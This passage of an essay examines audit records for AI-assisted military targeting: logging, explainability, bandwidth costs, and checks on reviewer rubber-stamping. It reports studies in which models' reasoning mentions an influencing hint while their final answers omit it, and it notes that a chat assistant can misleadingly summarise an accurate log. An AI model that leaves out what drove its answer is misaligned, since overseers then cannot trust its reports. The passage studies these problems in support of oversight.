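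The final answer, which is the part officers normally read, is less complete than the reasoning behind it. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of 10,506 similar cases. A log that saved only the displayed rationale would therefore lose evidence the system had produced.

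Some researchers think tests like these are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Consistent with this view, *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases many steps and the effect builds up, so each written step might still contribute to the answer. That is a good reason not to call the text a lie, but an investigator still needs to know about the hint. *Thought Branches* tests for causes by rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the answers, which is a finer version of removing the warehouse label. A record should keep the rationale because the officer read it, and should file it as an output.

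### Readable models or added explanations

The investigator could identify the label's exact effect because the last step was a formula. Solozobov makes the same distinction about his format, which he says lets a reviewer reconstruct the causes of a decision in rule-based and mixed systems. For a purely learned model, the format records the inputs, the outputs and who authorised the model's use, but not its internal reasoning.

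That favours readable models wherever they are good enough. But nobody has written a readable formula that recognises a lorry in a drone image as well as a learned model does. The alternative is to add an explanation afterwards, such as highlights on the image, but different methods may highlight different parts, so the record would have to include the method and its version. The example shows a sensible compromise, using learned models for images and text and a readable rule to combine their scores. The image score of 0.70 remains unexplained, but the officer can look at the image.

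A fixed formula may be less accurate than a learned ranking. It would not account for the informant's report and the database label coming from the same person, while a learned ranking might pick up such patterns. If tests showed that the learned ranking was right in 92% of cases and the formula in 90%, choosing the formula would mean 20 more errors per 1,000 recommendations, but reviewers could trace the errors and fix the rule. I think that would be worthwhile for fixed targets but doubtful for incoming missiles, where 20 errors could lead to the loss of a ship.

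### A brief display over a full record

The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, describes a commander who must answer for a recommendation that nobody could fully audit in the ninety seconds available. Showing the complete record on the screen would make this problem worse. The display should show the few items that could change the decision and leave the rest a click away. For Warehouse 14, those few items would be the image, the age of the oldest input the recommendation depends on, and the option of waiting.

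The software should warn users about old data separately, because adjusting the score may not be enough. If it halved the weight of any label more than two years old, Warehouse 14 would still score 0.75 and appear on the list. A warning that the recommendation fails without a six-year-old label is more useful than a warning that the data is old, and it would appear on far fewer targets. The ICRC wants systems to let users cross-check an output against another source. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces that would attach to each recommendation a justification the user can trace to the data consulted.

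Welder's Arc comes closest to joining the two layers. *Towards an AI-enabled Space Battle Management System* (Latif, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as software that automatically logs each algorithm's inputs and outputs and stores their hashes in a ledger shared between organisations. Operators see a short summary organised by observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and can question a chat assistant that draws on the ledger. Several of the paper's authors work for Space Protocol, which develops the software. The assistant's answers also need checking, because a language model can give a misleading summary of an accurate log.

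Automatic logging matters because officers under pressure will skip anything that needs extra keystrokes. But only the officer can give the reason for a decision, and the way the system asks for it can bias that decision. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation, tired staff have an incentive to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. When an officer has ten seconds to decide, it would be better to require no reasons for either and keep a recording of the voice circuit.

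### What the record costs

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports that hashing takes tens of microseconds per event, so even a thousand events would add less than a tenth of a second.

Bandwidth is a bigger constraint. Saving a one-megabyte image of a console every second for a 12-hour watch would produce about 43 gigabytes, which would take four days to send over a one-megabit-per-second link. Saving only the values that changed, at two kilobytes per second, would produce 86 megabytes and take about 12 minutes to send. Investigators could redraw the screen from those values if the developers had kept the old display software. A ship could also keep the full log on board and send a hash of it ashore every minute as a checkpoint, since a common type of hash is only 32 bytes long. The log itself could still be lost if the ship sank.

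Solozobov suggests light records for every event, fuller ones for a sample, and complete ones for high-stakes decisions. This saves space, but people may not know at the time which decisions are high-stakes. If a system kept full records only for the targets it proposed, an investigator could not find out why it had failed to flag a hospital next to one of them.

Classification may also prevent an investigator from reading the record, because a record that combines a drone image with an informant's report needs at least as much protection as the more secret of the two. NIST, the US standards institute whose supply-chain framework Welder's Arc adapts, recommends selective disclosure, in which an organisation shares the data needed to verify a history and protects the rest. The software in *aiAuthZ* can erase an entry's sensitive contents and still leave a chain that passes the check, because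 the hashes cover fingerprints of the contents. An inspector could then confirm the order of events without learning the informant's name, but a commander could also destroy embarrassing evidence. Erasure should therefore need approval from outside the command, even though the log would show that somebody had erased something.

### Writing for the reviewer

People behave differently when they know that somebody will read the log. An officer who handles two hundred targets in a shift may paste the same lawful-sounding sentence into every record, which fills the field but gives the investigator no information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that requiring approval for every decision leads to rubber-stamping when there are too many, and recommends limiting the workload and auditing a sample of the approvals. Sampling can catch careless approvals that happened to turn out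 well, which most reviews miss because they start from a disaster.

Quotas can distort approval and rejection rates. If a headquarters must approve 100 targets a day, officers will probably judge the hundredth more leniently. A minimum rejection rate would instead encourage them to reject a few harmless cases to reach it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about correction rates and says reviewers must combine them with a close examination of individual cases.

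*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how often a person overrides the software with how often the software is wrong. It says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its work. That conclusion is too strong when there are few recommendations. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that 50 recommendations contain no errors, so an officer who accepted all of them may have reviewed each one properly.

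The paper's other measure, planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, tests judgement more directly than viewing time does. An officer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so an audit would need many more than 20 planted errors to distinguish a good reviewer from an average one. In a real targeting queue, the system would also need to block planted entries from reaching a launch crew, even if the officer approves them.
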